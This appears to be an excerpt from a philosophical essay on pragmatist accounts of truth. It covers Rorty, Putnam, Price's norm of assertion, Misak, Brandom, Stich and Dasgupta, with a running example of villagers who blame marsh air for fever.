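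Crooked Timber's *Rorty’s Rhetoric of Anticipatory Retrospective* (2007) describes Rorty as torn. He wanted large social reforms and thought he was right about them, but did not think he could give his opponents rational grounds they were compelled to accept. These attitudes are compatible. A woman can have excellent reasons for thinking her brother drinks too much, although he will never accept them. Rorty's attitudes conflict only if having good reasons means being able to convince the people one is talking to. His account of justification comes close to this view when those people are one's peers.

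### Why listen to outsiders?

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that Rorty could not explain why people should seek agreement outside their own group. In a passage that Voparil quotes, Habermas argued that if "true" means justified by our standards because it is good for us, there is "no rational motive for expanding the circle". On that definition, the villagers would have no reason to care whether the visitor agrees with them about the air, because they already agree with one another.

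Rorty answered that a community's motive to ask outsiders what it may be missing comes from its sense of its own moral identity. He wrote that he belonged to a culture which worries that slavery and pogroms "seemed sensible and right to previous generations of white Christians". People with this worry have good reason to ask, but a village without such memories would lack the motive. The worry also depends on the distinction that Habermas accused Rorty of giving up. These people think their ancestors were wrong even though everyone those ancestors respected agreed with them, and they fear that the same may be true of themselves.

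The villagers have a simpler motive, because they want fewer fevers and the visitor may know how to prevent them. The visitor can offer the external criticism that Peirce demanded while appealing to something they care about. Rorty's later view made it easier for him to say that the villagers are mistaken. Begby (2026), in *From Pragmatist Anti-Metaphysics to Non-Ideal Epistemology?*, recalls that in 2000 the Norwegian philosopher Bjørn Ramberg persuaded Rorty to stop preaching that people must give up the notion of "getting things right". Rorty still denied that the world has one true description independent of human purposes, but he could now accept that once people are talking about what causes malaria, they can get it wrong even if they all agree.

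### Putnam's ideal conditions

For some years Putnam had a theory of how a whole community could agree on a falsehood. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he proposed that a statement is true if it would be justified under ideal conditions. He compared these conditions to the frictionless planes of physics, which engineers can approximate but not build. Unlike the Peircean ideal limit of inquiry, his view gives each statement its own ideal conditions, so nobody has to imagine a time when all questions have been answered. Putnam later spoke of conditions that are "good enough". To find out whether there is a chair in his study, for example, a person should be in the study, with the lights on, good eyesight and a clear head.

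On this theory, the bad-air belief is false whatever the village thinks, because it would not be justified under good conditions, which would include nets and microscopes. Putnam could say this without claiming to see the world from outside every human point of view. But Rorty objected that "justified under ideal conditions" could only mean acceptable to an ideal community, and that such a community would be ourselves as we should like to be. This hardly matters for nets and microscopes, since almost anyone who wants to know the cause of a fever will want them. But Putnam's neofascists would have their own idea of the best conditions for judging foreigners.

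Wellon reads Putnam's eventual retraction as a large step towards Rorty. On this reading, Putnam could not describe the ideal conditions without relying on values that Rorty would say belonged to Putnam's own culture. In lectures published in 1994, Putnam gave other reasons, including that some truths may be impossible to verify under any conditions. It may be true, for example, that there are no intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, but no observer could search every region of space to establish it.

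Putnam also decided that the theory did not solve the problem that had led him to it, which was how words can refer to things outside the mind. He had hoped to avoid this problem by explaining truth in terms of justification. But whether a person is in a lit room with good eyesight, and is not dreaming, also depends on things outside the mind, so the same problem arises when anyone asks whether the conditions are good. Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, traces Putnam's move from this theory to what Putnam called "the natural realism of the common man". On this later view, people who look at a chair perceive the chair itself, not a mental copy of it, and they can talk about it without first solving the problem.

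Wellon's conclusion that Putnam should have accepted Rorty's position does not follow from Putnam's lack of a replacement for his old theory. The example of the extraterrestrials suggests that truth can go beyond what even an ideal community could justify, which is a reason not to tie truth to any community. Putnam could also keep his second principle, that warrant does not depend on the majority, without defining truth or warrant. However, he did lose his general explanation of why one community's standards are better than another's.

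### The cruel town

*Pragmatism and Moral Objectivity* (Klenk 2021) discusses two cases from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. In one, a group of people believe that an animal's pain does not matter, and this fits with all their other beliefs and traditions. In the other, the emperor Caligula aims only to make others suffer as much as possible, and does so with perfect consistency. To see what Rorty and Putnam could say about such people, we can imagine a town upriver from the marsh whose citizens work captives to death draining the land. The citizens know how much the captives suffer and have no false beliefs about drainage or fevers, but their priests, judges and teachers all hold that a captive's suffering does not count.

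Real communities are seldom so well informed. Slaveholders often told themselves that slaves were contented or felt less pain than other people, and testimony can refute that. Geras (1995), in *Language, Truth and Justice*, argues that if truth is wholly internal to each community's practices, victims lose their best weapon, "that of telling what really happened". A captive who describes a killing that the town's records leave out would only be offering another story. This is a strong objection to anyone who makes facts depend on how a community talks. Putnam made a similar point about Rorty's appeals to solidarity, in a passage quoted in First Things' *Rorty, the disappointed realist*, arguing that people cannot feel solidarity with others unless they believe those others really exist. After 2000 Rorty could agree that the captive is right about the facts and the records are wrong.

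The captives live in the town and do not share these standards, so it is also misleading to say that the whole town does. Rorty treats who counts as one of "us" as a moral and political question, so he need not let the citizens answer it for everyone. Gibbard's first case is harder in this respect because the animals cannot object.

The citizens could concede everything the captives say about their suffering and carry on as before. Putnam wrote elsewhere that practices are right or wrong depending on how they square with our standards, and standards depending on how they square with our practices. In the town, standards and practices fit together perfectly. Rorty admitted in 1982 that we cannot tell torturers they are betraying something within themselves. He quoted Jean-Paul Sartre, who said that if people chose fascism after his death and others let them, fascism would be the truth of man,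 "and so much the worse for us". With those last words, Sartre condemns the fascists by standards they would not accept. Rorty could condemn the town in the same way, but neither he nor Putnam had an argument that would move its citizens. Russell's independent standard of justice would not move them either, unless they already cared about it.

Klenk thinks many ethical theories either allow anything that is coherent or are "smug", in that their defenders rely on their own outlook to show that they are right and others wrong. He argues that Misak's version of Peirce avoids both faults. On her view, a true moral belief would withstand all experience and argument, and anyone who wants the truth has to consider other people's experience as well as their own. This counts against citizens who have never asked the captives anything, but not against Caligula, who takes a close interest in what his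 victims feel. To get from "they suffer terribly" to "we ought to stop", Misak needs the premise that their suffering matters, which the citizens deny. If she relies on that premise anyway, she is judging from her own outlook, as Rorty did. That seems more an unavoidable part of judging anything than a fault.

Recent defenders of Rorty look for a standard within his own commitments. Voparil takes from Ramberg the idea that people can criticise and reform their practices, though not all at once by a standard independent of experience. Ramberg also explained intellectual authoritarianism, in Rorty's sense, as finding an excuse to act against other people without talking to them. On Voparil's reading, Rorty's pragmatism therefore requires people to listen to those they have excluded. The town fails this test if it has never let the captives answer. But citizens who listened politely and changed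 nothing would be harder to fault, and the test offers little protection to animals. Voparil also accepts that the test comes from the moral commitments of democratic communities. The philosopher Joseph Margolis, whom Voparil cites, thought that norms rooted in a community's way of life could only be "second best", because people have no universal tribunal to confirm them.

A captive can be right that the town is wronging him even if there is no tribunal and no citizen will accept his reasons. Rorty could agree, but not if he also held that the woman with the forty beds needs her neighbours' agreement for her claim to be warranted.

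## Is truth a rule built into making assertions?

If a captive can be right when every citizen rejects his reasons, people must be able to criticize an assertion without appealing to what its audience accepts. The Australian philosopher Huw Price argues that ordinary speakers do this whenever they disagree. In "Truth as Convenient Friction" (2003), he described how people treat one another's assertions and found that they habitually apply a norm of truth.

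Price can thus answer critics who say that pragmatists only describe, because a description of a practice can include its norms. A full description of tennis includes the rule that a serve into the net is a fault, and a spectator who knows this rule can tell when the umpire has made a bad call. Pragmatists who describe conversation may likewise find standards of correctness that speakers already use, without adding any of their own.

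### Three norms and the Mo'ans

Price distinguished three norms of assertion, each of which gives other people some reason to criticise a speaker:

1. A speaker is at fault if she does not believe what she asserts.
2. A speaker is at fault if she lacks adequate grounds, by her own lights, for what she asserts.
3. A speaker is at fault if what she asserts is not so, however sincere she is and however good her grounds.

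A man who thinks marsh air is deadly but calls it harmless so that he can sell his house breaks the first norm. If he believes it is harmless, but only on a hunch he knows is worthless, he breaks the second by saying so. A careful physician in 1850 who blamed marsh air for malaria broke only the third, because he was wrong about the cause.

Nobody needs a theory of truth to apply the third norm. A woman who believes that insects, not air, cause the fever will find fault with anyone who blames the air. She judges them by her own opinion about the fever, and if she is wrong, other people can find fault with her in the same way.

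To show what this norm adds, Price imagined speakers who follow only the first two, and called them Mo'ans, after the "merely opinionated assertions" they make. Two of them might be talking beside the marsh. The man says that bad air causes the fever, and the woman says that insects do. He asks whether she really believes that, and she does. He asks what grounds she has, and she says that she slept under a net for two summers and stayed well. "Then you may say so," he replies, "and I may say that it's the air, because my family moved uphill and got better." She agrees that he may, and they drop the subject.

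Neither has broken a rule, so neither is open to criticism. The man may take her two summers as evidence if he is curious, but the practice puts no pressure on him to do so. Mo'ans could even have the word "true", if they used it the way a diner says "Same for me" after someone else orders the fish. The next diner can order beef without implying that anyone made a mistake.

Price (2026), in *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg*, points out that a speaker can cancel the third norm by saying "My own opinion is that...". People also tend to suspend it in matters of taste. If one friend thinks strawberry ice cream is the best and another prefers chocolate, they usually don't argue about it. Price treats such no-fault disagreements as exceptions that show the norm applies elsewhere. Knowles (2026), in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Naturalism*, thinks they are too weak a basis for a theory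 because they could have other explanations. Perhaps the friends are only expressing feelings, or perhaps they don't argue because nothing depends on the answer.

An example from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1903–1930) gives Price better support. A man refuses a cake because he thinks it would make him ill. In Misak's version (*Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth Pluralist*, 2026), an excellent baker made the cake from the finest ingredients, the man has no allergies, and the baker wishes him no harm. We may call the man irrational if he knows all this, and merely mistaken if he doesn't. Ramsey noted that when we "dispute with him or condemn him" we may bring in any fact we know, including facts he could not have known. We therefore judge his belief by something besides his grounds for it, even though nobody has eaten the cake.

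### Rorty's replies

Price was answering a 1995 paper in which Rorty denied that truth is a goal separate from justification. Rorty argued that if a distinction makes no difference to practice, it should make none to philosophy, and that the distinction between truth and justification makes no difference to "my decisions about what to do". Someone who wants to know what causes the fever can only look for good reasons to believe one thing or another, and can't then look for the truth as a separate step.

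Price accepted Rorty's test and said that truth passes it because it makes a difference to how people treat one another, though not to how each of them forms a belief. In Price's words, "Truth is the grit that makes our individual opinions engage with one another." The woman with the net can weigh her evidence without the notion of truth, but she needs it to think that the man is wrong despite his grounds.

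Rorty sent Price comments, and their exchange appeared in 2010, three years after Rorty's death. Rorty first suggested that people find fault with each other's opinions when they have to act together. In his example, nobody argues about ice cream until the manufacturers announce that they will make only one flavour. Price answered that this is the wrong way to separate disagreements in which people find fault from those in which they don't. Philosophers argue about questions that affect no shared project. People also disagree about whether a question matters for cooperation, and they treat that as something a person can get wrong.

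Knowles thinks Rorty's suggestion deserves more credit, because people often end a disagreement with "Whatever". They sometimes argue about questions that make no practical difference, but that would not trouble Rorty, who wanted to reform practice. Knowles gives a fair account of when people argue, but Rorty's suggestion does not explain why they can still think each other wrong after they stop. Two friends can drop an argument about the year a bridge opened because neither cares much, and each will still think the other has the wrong year.

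Rorty also doubted that Mo'ans could exist. If creatures never tried to correct one another, he saw no reason to count their noises as assertions, and he held that nobody can justify a belief by her own standards without knowing what it is to justify a belief to others. Price took this as a concession. He had imagined the Mo'ans to find out what speakers would lose without the third norm, and he argued that if they would lose assertion itself, the norm makes an enormous difference.

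Price was too quick here. Rorty's argument shows that speakers have to correct one another somehow, but they could do so by shared standards of justification. If the Mo'ans adopted such standards and scolded anyone who fell short, they would have plenty of arguments but still no norm of truth. Price's better reply is that people also challenge the shared standards. The woman who kept records of forty beds thinks her neighbours are wrong about the fever even though they have met every standard the village has, so she can't express her criticism by appealing to a rule about meeting those standards.

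Two of Rorty's defenders, Michael Bacon and David Macarthur, reply that justification in his sense was never so rigid. According to Macarthur, people who satisfy their community's norms are still under pressure to change their views in light of better information and more critical methods. Knowles objects that this defence relies on Rorty's views from 2000 onward, after Ramberg had persuaded him that people can get things right or wrong. The objection seems correct. If "better" means better by the village's standards, the woman's records put no pressure on anybody. If it means more likely to be right about the fever, Macarthur has in effect accepted Price's norm.

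In "Intellectual Hope as Convenient Friction" (2015), the philosopher Albert Atkin suggested that Peirce's hope that inquiry will answer the question at hand could supply the friction Price wanted, without a separate norm of truth. People who hope to settle a question together have a reason to keep talking when they disagree. The Mo'ans, who go home instead, seem to lack any such hope.

Hope explains some of what holds inquirers together, particularly when progress is slow. But people find fault with each other's claims even when they have no hope of settling the question. Moore's whist players cannot discover who held the seven of diamonds, yet a player who remembered holding it would think that anyone who denied this was wrong. The hope also seems to depend on the norm. Someone who hopes that inquiry will settle whether air or insects cause the fever hopes that it will show at least one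 party to be mistaken. Someone who hopes only that everybody will end up saying the same thing need not hope for this, and the village council could fulfil that hope by burning the nets.

### Misak on what believers take on

Price's norm applies to what people say to one another. Misak proposes a similar norm for belief, which would apply even in private. *Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy* cites an article in which she and Robert Talisse call truth a "constitutive norm" of belief and assertion. A constitutive norm helps make an activity what it is. The rules for moving the pieces are constitutive of chess, for example, so someone who moves them wherever he likes is not playing chess at all.

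Misak's argument begins with what a belief commits a person to. A villager who believes that the air alone causes the fever takes this to be how things are. He therefore has to expect that people who sleep under a net that lets in air will fall ill as often as anyone else. If they stay well, that counts against his belief, and if a neighbour asks why he holds it, he owes her a reason. If he announces that no evidence could ever count against his belief, he takes back the claim that this is how things are. She concludes that he no longer believes it in the full sense.

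Kappner's objection that the Assassins never tested their belief is weaker if Misak is describing a norm rather than a psychological fact. A driver who runs a red light is still subject to the traffic laws. In the same way, the hermit on the hill can believe that the air is bad and still fail to meet his obligations as a believer. Only a person who rejects all evidence in principle has stopped believing, and few people go that far. Most dogmatists cite the evidence that suits them and make excuses for dismissing the rest.

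The extreme case is still awkward for a pragmatist. Suppose the hermit does say that nothing could change his mind, and goes on shutting his window at dusk. Peirce defined belief as a habit of action, and the hermit's habit hasn't changed. But he has lost the standing to tell the visitor that she is wrong. Since he won't let any reason change his attitude, he can't complain when others don't treat it as a reason for anything.

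In *Truth, Politics, Morality* (2000), Misak used this argument against people who refuse to listen to those outside their own group. Her main example was Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933 and thought that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy. Schmitt presented his views as correct and argued for them, so on Misak's account he was obliged to consider evidence and arguments against them, including the experience of people he wished to exclude. Her argument does not apply to a tyrant who only wants power and does not claim that his views are true.

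None of this defines truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pragmatic theories focus on what people mean or do when they call a statement true, rather than on what makes it true. Lost facts, such as the number of Churchill's sneezes, therefore don't threaten Misak's account. She only needs to say that anyone who asserts that he sneezed forty times in 1945 is answerable to whatever evidence may turn up, even if none ever does. But a villager cannot learn from her account whether air or insects cause the fever, and has to look at the beds to find out.

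Misak also thinks the same commitments apply in every subject. Crispin Wright and some other philosophers hold that truth may be one property in talk about physical objects, such as correspondence with reality, and a different one in mathematics or ethics. Misak replies that there is one concept of truth and many ways of finding out what is true. Her examples include the desk in front of her, whether arsenic is poisonous, and whether women should be able to choose an early abortion. If she is right, reasons can support or undermine the captive's claim that the town is wronging him, just as they can when the visitor blames mosquitoes. His claim could then be true even if it would not move the citizens.

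### Brandom on commitments and mistakes

Robert Brandom, an American philosopher who studied under Rorty, goes further than Price. He thinks nobody can describe assertion without normative words. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he rejects two simpler ideas of what a norm is.

Norms cannot all be rules that people state and consult, because people can misapply a rule. If applying a rule correctly always required another rule, that rule would need a third, and so on without end. At some point people must act correctly without consulting anything. Brandom concluded that the rules people state depend on norms implicit in what they do.

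A norm is not just a regularity in what people do, because any stretch of behaviour fits many patterns, and some of them will allow for whatever the person does next. If a toll keeper charges ninety-nine carts a penny each and lets the hundredth through free, his record fits the pattern "charge every cart", with one mistake at the end, but it also fits "charge every cart except each hundredth one", with no mistake. The record therefore cannot determine what would count as a mistake. Adding what the toll keeper is disposed to do in other circumstances does not help, since tired people are disposed to make mistakes.

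We can't define a mistake as whatever leads to a penalty, such as his employer docking his wages, because she can impose a penalty wrongly and her behaviour is also a record that fits many patterns. Brandom accepted that people institute norms by treating one another's acts as correct or incorrect, and that it is always a further question whether they were correct to do so.

In Brandom's account, assertions are moves in a practice of this kind. A visitor who tells a villager that mosquitoes breed in rain barrels commits herself to that claim and to what follows from it, for instance that an open barrel beside the door is dangerous. She also entitles him to repeat the claim and to refer anyone who questions it to her. Speakers keep track of one another's commitments and of which ones each speaker is entitled to. A historian can grant that the physician of 1850 was committed to the bad-air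 theory and entitled to it, without accepting it herself. On Brandom's account, she is then calling his belief justified but not true, because calling it true would mean taking on the commitment herself.

Brandom had worked out part of this in *Pragmatism Phenomenalism and Truth Talk* (1988). He thought the classical pragmatists' idea was to start from what people do when they take something to be true. He found this more promising than the popular reading, which reduces pragmatism to the slogan that the truth is what works and treats its founders as looking for a property that all true beliefs share.

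Brandom was more critical of how the pragmatists explained what beliefs mean. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000) he complained that they had looked only at what follows from a claim and neglected what entitles a person to make it. Someone who knows that one shouldn't repeat a remark in poor taste, but has no idea which remarks those are, hardly understands the phrase "in poor taste". Brandom thought that philosophers who explain meaning only by the evidence for a claim make the opposite mistake, because a parrot can be trained to squawk "red" at red things without knowing that red things are coloured.

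This criticism explains why Clifford's shipowner is a problem for anyone who judges beliefs only by their results, because he was at fault for how he formed his belief. The problem is worse for James than for Peirce or Dewey. Peirce's scratch test for hardness also entitles us to call a thing hard, and Dewey counted only consequences that inquirers bring about to solve their problem.

Brandom's description uses normative words from the start, so critics cannot accuse him of leaving norms out. He also does not try to derive norms from facts about behaviour, which would violate the principle that no description settles what is correct. But a critic may think that he assumes what pragmatists promised to explain. Price hopes to avoid this assumption by describing in ordinary causal terms how creatures came to treat one another's assertions as faulty.

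### Opting out

The villager with the dry house can admit that there is a norm of truth and still ask why it applies to him, because describing a norm, even a useful one, doesn't show that anyone is bound by it. An anthropologist might study a people who treat left-handedness as a disgrace. She might describe exactly how they enforce this norm and discover that it saves them trouble at meals, but nobody would conclude that left-handed people ought to be ashamed.

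In 2006 the philosopher David Enoch raised a difficulty of this kind for the idea that some norms bind us because they are part of what it is to act. Someone could reply that he is content to be a "shmagent", who does nearly everything an agent does but lacks whatever aim agents are supposed to have. A villager could similarly say that he makes "shmassertions" instead of assertions, and that the only difference is that he is never at fault if his shmassertions are false. If Misak tells him that he doesn't really believe what he says, he can give up the word "belief" too.

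In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau (2013) takes a view that suits this villager. He accepts that some prescriptions about what to believe are sound, but thinks they come from general considerations such as moral or personal value, not from a special norm of belief. On this view, the visitor can tell the villager to listen because his neighbours' children may die, but cannot also argue that the nature of belief requires it.

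One answer is that opting out is harder than it looks, because the villager has to make ordinary assertions to tell his neighbours about his new policy and to defend it when they object. Rorty's doubts about the Mo'ans support this answer, since speakers who never corrected anybody might have no language in which to opt out. But a person can be unable to leave a practice and still have no reason to follow its rules. For example, a conscript's inability to leave the army does not show that he ought to want a clean rifle.

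A community could also opt out of the norm only in part. Suppose the people of a village treat false assertions as faulty unless an elder made them. They still argue, demand reasons and correct one another, so they certainly have a language. The fact that speech needs some norm of this general kind therefore does not show that it needs Price's norm rather than the villagers'. Shamik Dasgupta has raised a similar problem about rival standards against philosophers who take truth to be correspondence.

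The elders' privilege is less stable than it seems, however. Under Price's third norm, a false assertion is incorrect and its speaker deserves some criticism for it. The villagers can drop the criticism by bowing to the elder and saying nothing. But a woman who believes that insects, not air, cause the fever would contradict herself if she also believed that the elder is right to blame the air, whatever the village's rules about criticism. So the man who makes shmassertions may escape criticism, but if he says that the air causes the fever and it doesn't, he has still said something false.

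The visitor can still decline to care, and giving him a reason to care takes other arguments. The best of these concern how he uses his words. If he tells a newcomer that the house beside the marsh is safe with the windows shut, he knows she will rely on him. He can protect himself by saying that it is only his opinion, but then she will ask somebody else. If he lets her take his words as an assertion and explains afterwards that he was following different rules, he has no good defence. We can then blame him for the ordinary wrong of misleading people, as Papineau would expect.

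### Does the norm survive an explanation of its use?

Price defends the norm by its effects. Because people treat disagreement as a sign that somebody is at fault, they argue, and arguing corrects mistakes that the Mo'ans would leave alone. Price now presents the Mo'ans as part of an "imaginary genealogy", Bernard Williams's term for a fictional story about how a practice could have arisen, which shows what the practice is for. The American philosopher Donald Davidson had described two creatures that usually respond alike to the same danger. One day only one of them reacts, and the danger never appears, which makes the idea of a mistake possible. Davidson thought that how creatures come to have this idea was "probably beyond our powers to tell". Price suggests that early speakers, who as social creatures already blamed and praised each other, acquired it by blaming those who disagreed with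 them and praising those who agreed.

Paul Showler objected in 2021 that people who accepted such a story might lose their respect for the norm. If a woman has watched her neighbours quarrel fruitlessly about politics for years, and then learns that people argue because they naturally treat disagreement as fault, she may well decide that there is no truth about politics to find, and give up arguing. Price had already answered a similar worry. He argued that people could no more stop caring about truth than they could lose interest in food or sex on learning where those desires come from. If they could, he added, that would be a reason for "keeping the conclusion quiet", not for thinking it false.

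He is right that a harmful theory can be true. But the village council also has beliefs that last only while nobody knows how it maintains them, and pragmatists had hoped to recommend something better. The comparison with food is not reassuring either, because people do stop arguing about whole subjects, as Showler's example suggests.

Knowles turns the objection into a dilemma about what the norm is for. The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people reason with one another mainly to persuade, not to reach the truth. If the norm exists to help people win others over, someone who learns this may find it hard to go on arguing in good faith. If it exists because it helps people find out about their surroundings, knowing this would give them a reason to keep it. But Price would then have to admit that some beliefs answer to the world in a way that others do not. He has always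 resisted this division because he denies that truth is a relation between language and the world that could explain anything.

The second option is a problem for Price's larger programme, but a pragmatist who does not share that programme can accept the division. The woman with the forty beds and her neighbours have good reason to treat their disagreement as a sign that somebody is wrong, because there are insects in the marsh, and people who argue about the cause of a fever are more likely to hang nets. It is harder to say what people learn about their surroundings from a moral argument. Suppose a citizen of the cruel town came to believe that his ancestors argued about right and wrong only to keep their allies together. He would have no allies to lose by ignoring the captives, and learning how the norm is useful would give him no reason to listen to them.

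## Do other theories of truth have normative grounds of their own?

A correspondence theorist can tell the villagers that their belief about bad air does not agree with how things are. She has described how the belief relates to the marsh, but a villager may ask why he should want his beliefs to agree with reality. James complained that he saw no reason to copy reality for its own sake. Beliefs relate to the world in countless ways, so she also has to explain why the relation she calls truth matters more than the others.

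A correspondence theorist could adopt Price's norm of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she too can recognise truth as a norm of assertion, and would add only that truth requires correspondence to reality. But the norm's authority would then come from how people treat one another's assertions, which pragmatists also describe.

### Stich's genie

The American philosopher Stephen Stich compared truth with its rivals in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). Psychologists such as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found that intelligent people often reason badly, and Stich wanted to know what would count as reasoning better. In a summary of his argument, Stich (1991) imagined a genie who offers to change how our minds form beliefs. One change would give us more justified beliefs, and another more true ones. Stich thought that most people would find neither offer especially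 tempting once they clearly understood it.

Stich took beliefs to be states of the brain. A brain state can be true or false only if some rule pairs it with a possible state of affairs, and the rule we use depends partly on causal chains that link parts of the belief to things in the world. In the belief that Thales drank water, one part is linked to a certain Greek sage and another to H2O, so the belief is true if that sage drank H2O. But another rule pairs the second part with "H2O or XYZ", where XYZ is an imaginary liquid just like water except in its chemistry. This rule defines a rival property, which Stich called TRUTH*, and the belief would have it if Thales drank either liquid.

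Every such rule yields a property of this kind, and Stich thought that we had inherited ours largely by historical accident. He said the same of justification. The philosopher Alvin Goldman held that a belief is justified if the process behind it would produce mostly true beliefs in "normal worlds", possible worlds that fit our general picture of what exists. Choosing different worlds would give us a different notion of justification, and Stich saw nothing special about the one we have.

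Something can matter even if its history is accidental. It may be an accident that English has a word for exactly the sensations we call pain, but pain is still worth avoiding. Stich could answer that we can say what is bad about pain, and that defenders of truth owe a similar explanation. In *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies* (1991), his reply to four critics, he described the analysis of our words for good thinking as "domestic cognitive anthropology". A philosopher who works out what English speakers mean by "justified" has described one people's standards, and someone else might describe those of the Yoruba. A parent who wants to teach her children to reason well can ask why she should follow either set of standards. Stich was in effect raising the normative objection against philosophers who were not pragmatists.

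### Does inquiry lose its point?

Loewer (1993), in *The Value of Truth*, found Stich's claim astonishing. If true beliefs have no value, people's efforts to discover the truth rest on an illusion. We would also have reason to doubt that scientists ought to look for true theories, or that lying is wrong.

The practical loss could be serious. Haack (1995) recalls Peirce's distinction between genuine inquiry and "sham reasoning", which makes a case for a conclusion fixed in advance. Peirce predicted that if sham reasoning became common, people would come to see reasoning as "mainly decorative". The chemist who chooses small samples to protect a paint manufacturer is a sham reasoner, and if many chemists did the same, paint would be dangerous to buy. But this shows only that people are better off if they care about truth, which James already held.

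Miščević (1991) argued that it is self-defeating to claim that truth is worthless. If the truth of that claim has good consequences, then at least one truth matters, and the claim is false. This refutes the claim but not Stich's position. Stich accepted that particular true beliefs are often useful, but doubted that truth was the best property to aim at.

Stich's own goals raise another problem. Solomon (1994), reviewing the book, points out that he wanted to judge reasoning by how well it serves ends such as health, happiness and the welfare of one's children, yet he also allowed scientists the goal of "discovering and coming to accept important truths of nature". She adds that the psychologists' experiments give no reason to think people are better at reaching happiness than truth. She also objects that having several acceptable concepts of truth would not be a reason to stop caring about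 it. At most, we would have to give up the idea that exactly one set of sentences is true. A sentence true by one concept would occasionally be false by another, but Stich had not shown that the concepts could differ enough to reverse true and false.

Loewer answered Stich with a calculation. In his simplest case, a person has to choose between two acts. One is worth 10 to her if a certain proposition is true and nothing otherwise. The other is worth 8 if the proposition is false and nothing otherwise. She thinks the proposition has a 60 per cent chance of being true. If she has to act at once, her best choice is worth 6 on average. If she can find out the truth first, she has a 60 per cent chance of getting 10 and a 40 per cent chance of getting 8, which averages 9.2. Finding out is therefore worth 3.2 to her, and she ought to do it unless it would lose her more than that. If her beliefs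 instead had a rival property that always made her believe the opposite of the truth, she would get nothing.

Stich's opposing example was Harry, whose plane is going to crash. In Loewer's version, the plane leaves at eight, but Harry will miss it and live if he believes that it leaves at nine. We can define a property that belongs to all the same beliefs as truth, except that it belongs to the belief that the plane leaves at nine and not to the belief that it leaves at eight. Harry would be better off if his beliefs had that property. Loewer replied that a good policy can have a bad outcome, as when someone sensibly bets that the next card will not be an ace and an ace turns up. He gave the eight o'clock plane one chance in fifty of crashing. On his figures, learning the real departure time is worth 10.4 to Harry on average, compared with about 9 for coming to believe the wrong one.

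Harry also could not have a good reason to adopt the rival policy. To know that he would be better off believing that the plane leaves at nine, he would have to know that the eight o'clock plane was going to crash, and then he could stay at home without any false beliefs. And he could not knowingly aim at a false belief and still hold it unless he forgot how he had acquired it, because anyone who believes that the plane leaves at nine is committed to thinking this true.

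*True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* (2010) also rejects Stich's argument, because truth can be useful even if some rival is more useful, just as a moped can be a good way of getting to work even if there are better ones. But it has a different reason for denying that truth is useful. If one brand of hammer is sturdy and blue, and another is fragile and yellow, the blue hammers drive nails better, but not because they are blue. The paper argues that when someone acts on a true belief and succeeds, its truth is just as irrelevant, because the person would still have succeeded if the belief had had a related property without being true. Even if this is right, someone who wants to succeed would still have a good reason to seek true beliefs, just as a carpenter who can see a hammer's colour but cannot test its strength has a good reason to buy the blue one.

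Loewer first sketched his argument in 1981, in a defence of James's claim that the truth pays. He admitted that it covers only beliefs that bear on a decision the person faces, so it gives nobody a reason to count the dots on a playing card correctly. Kornblith (1993), in *Epistemic normativity*, tried to show that such reasons apply more widely. He held that the norms for belief are conditional on our desires and yet apply to everyone. McGrath, in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, explains that anyone who uses beliefs to weigh costs and benefits has a reason to follow certain norms centred on truth, whatever they desire. This seems to include Stich, who said he wanted to know which ways of reasoning would lead to the things he values, and who would have little use for a false answer.

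Correspondence theorists can therefore say why people ought to care about truth. But this "ought" is conditional, like the one James compared to health, and his opponents rejected that one as too weak.

### Addition and quaddition

In *Undoing the Truth Fetish*, a draft dated May 2025, the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta asks what could give truth more authority than this. He uses quaddition, an arithmetical function that Saul Kripke made famous in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Quaddition gives the same result as addition when both numbers are smaller than 57, and otherwise gives 5. So 68 and 57 make 125 by addition and 5 by quaddition.

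Suppose the village clerk has recorded 68 fevers below the hill and 57 on it, and writes down a total of 125. His answer fits addition but not quaddition. A mathematician can say what each function yields for any two numbers, but she cannot tell from this which of them the clerk's answer ought to fit.

Dasgupta thinks theories of truth leave the same gap. A correspondence theorist tells us which relation connects words with the world, perhaps a causal one. That relation connects the plus sign with addition, so "68 + 57 = 125" is true. But another relation connects the plus sign with quaddition and treats every other word as before. It yields a parallel property, which Dasgupta calls "quuth". The sentence "68 + 57 = 5" has quuth, though it is false, and "68 + 57 = 125" lacks it.

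Truth does not depend on what anyone thinks, as correspondence theorists often stress, but neither does quuth. If everybody in the village forgot how to count, "68 + 57 = 5" would still have quuth. So independence from opinion cannot be what makes truth, rather than quuth, the standard of correctness.

Stich asked which property we would want our beliefs to have, whereas Dasgupta asks why a belief that lacks one of these properties is a mistake. The man who miscounts the dots on a playing card has made a mistake even if he does not care, so a list of reasons for wanting true beliefs would not fully answer Dasgupta's question.

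Quaddition is probably an artificial function, and truth is probably a simpler or more natural relation than quuth, but this is another description. A tax with a single rate is simpler than one with exemptions, yet it may be less fair. Naturalness does not seem to be necessary for value either. Loewer pointed out that money is not a natural kind and that what counts as money depends on people's attitudes, but nobody concludes that money has no value.

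According to Dasgupta, this leaves the correspondence theorist with a dilemma. She can say that beliefs ought to be true and that this is a basic normative fact, meaning that no other fact explains it and it does not reduce to any description of the world. Otherwise, she has to admit that nothing privileges truth over quuth apart from what people do. On this second view, we call the clerk's total correct because our practices of counting and checking treat it as correct, and to be true is only to be true by the standards of our practices. This pragmatist conclusion is close to Rorty's.

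### Could human interests decide?

James would have had a simpler answer, that people have an interest in truth and none in quuth. If the clerk orders a dose of quinine for each fever, he needs 125 doses, and an order for 5 would leave most of the sick without any.

Dasgupta rejects this answer as well. Saying that a standard serves human interests is another description of it, and doesn't explain why that makes it the correct one. Adding that human interests simply ought to be served would introduce another basic normative fact. And if no standard is privileged in itself, then neither is the standard of serving human interests.

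Stich ran into a similar difficulty. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman told him that his argument against caring about true beliefs could be turned into an argument against caring whether our desires come true. Harman didn't give the details, and Stich replied that he had tried several times to work them out without success. In Stich's version, the genie offers to change our desires so that the world satisfies more of them, as a Stoic might advise. Stich observed that hardly anyone would be tempted.

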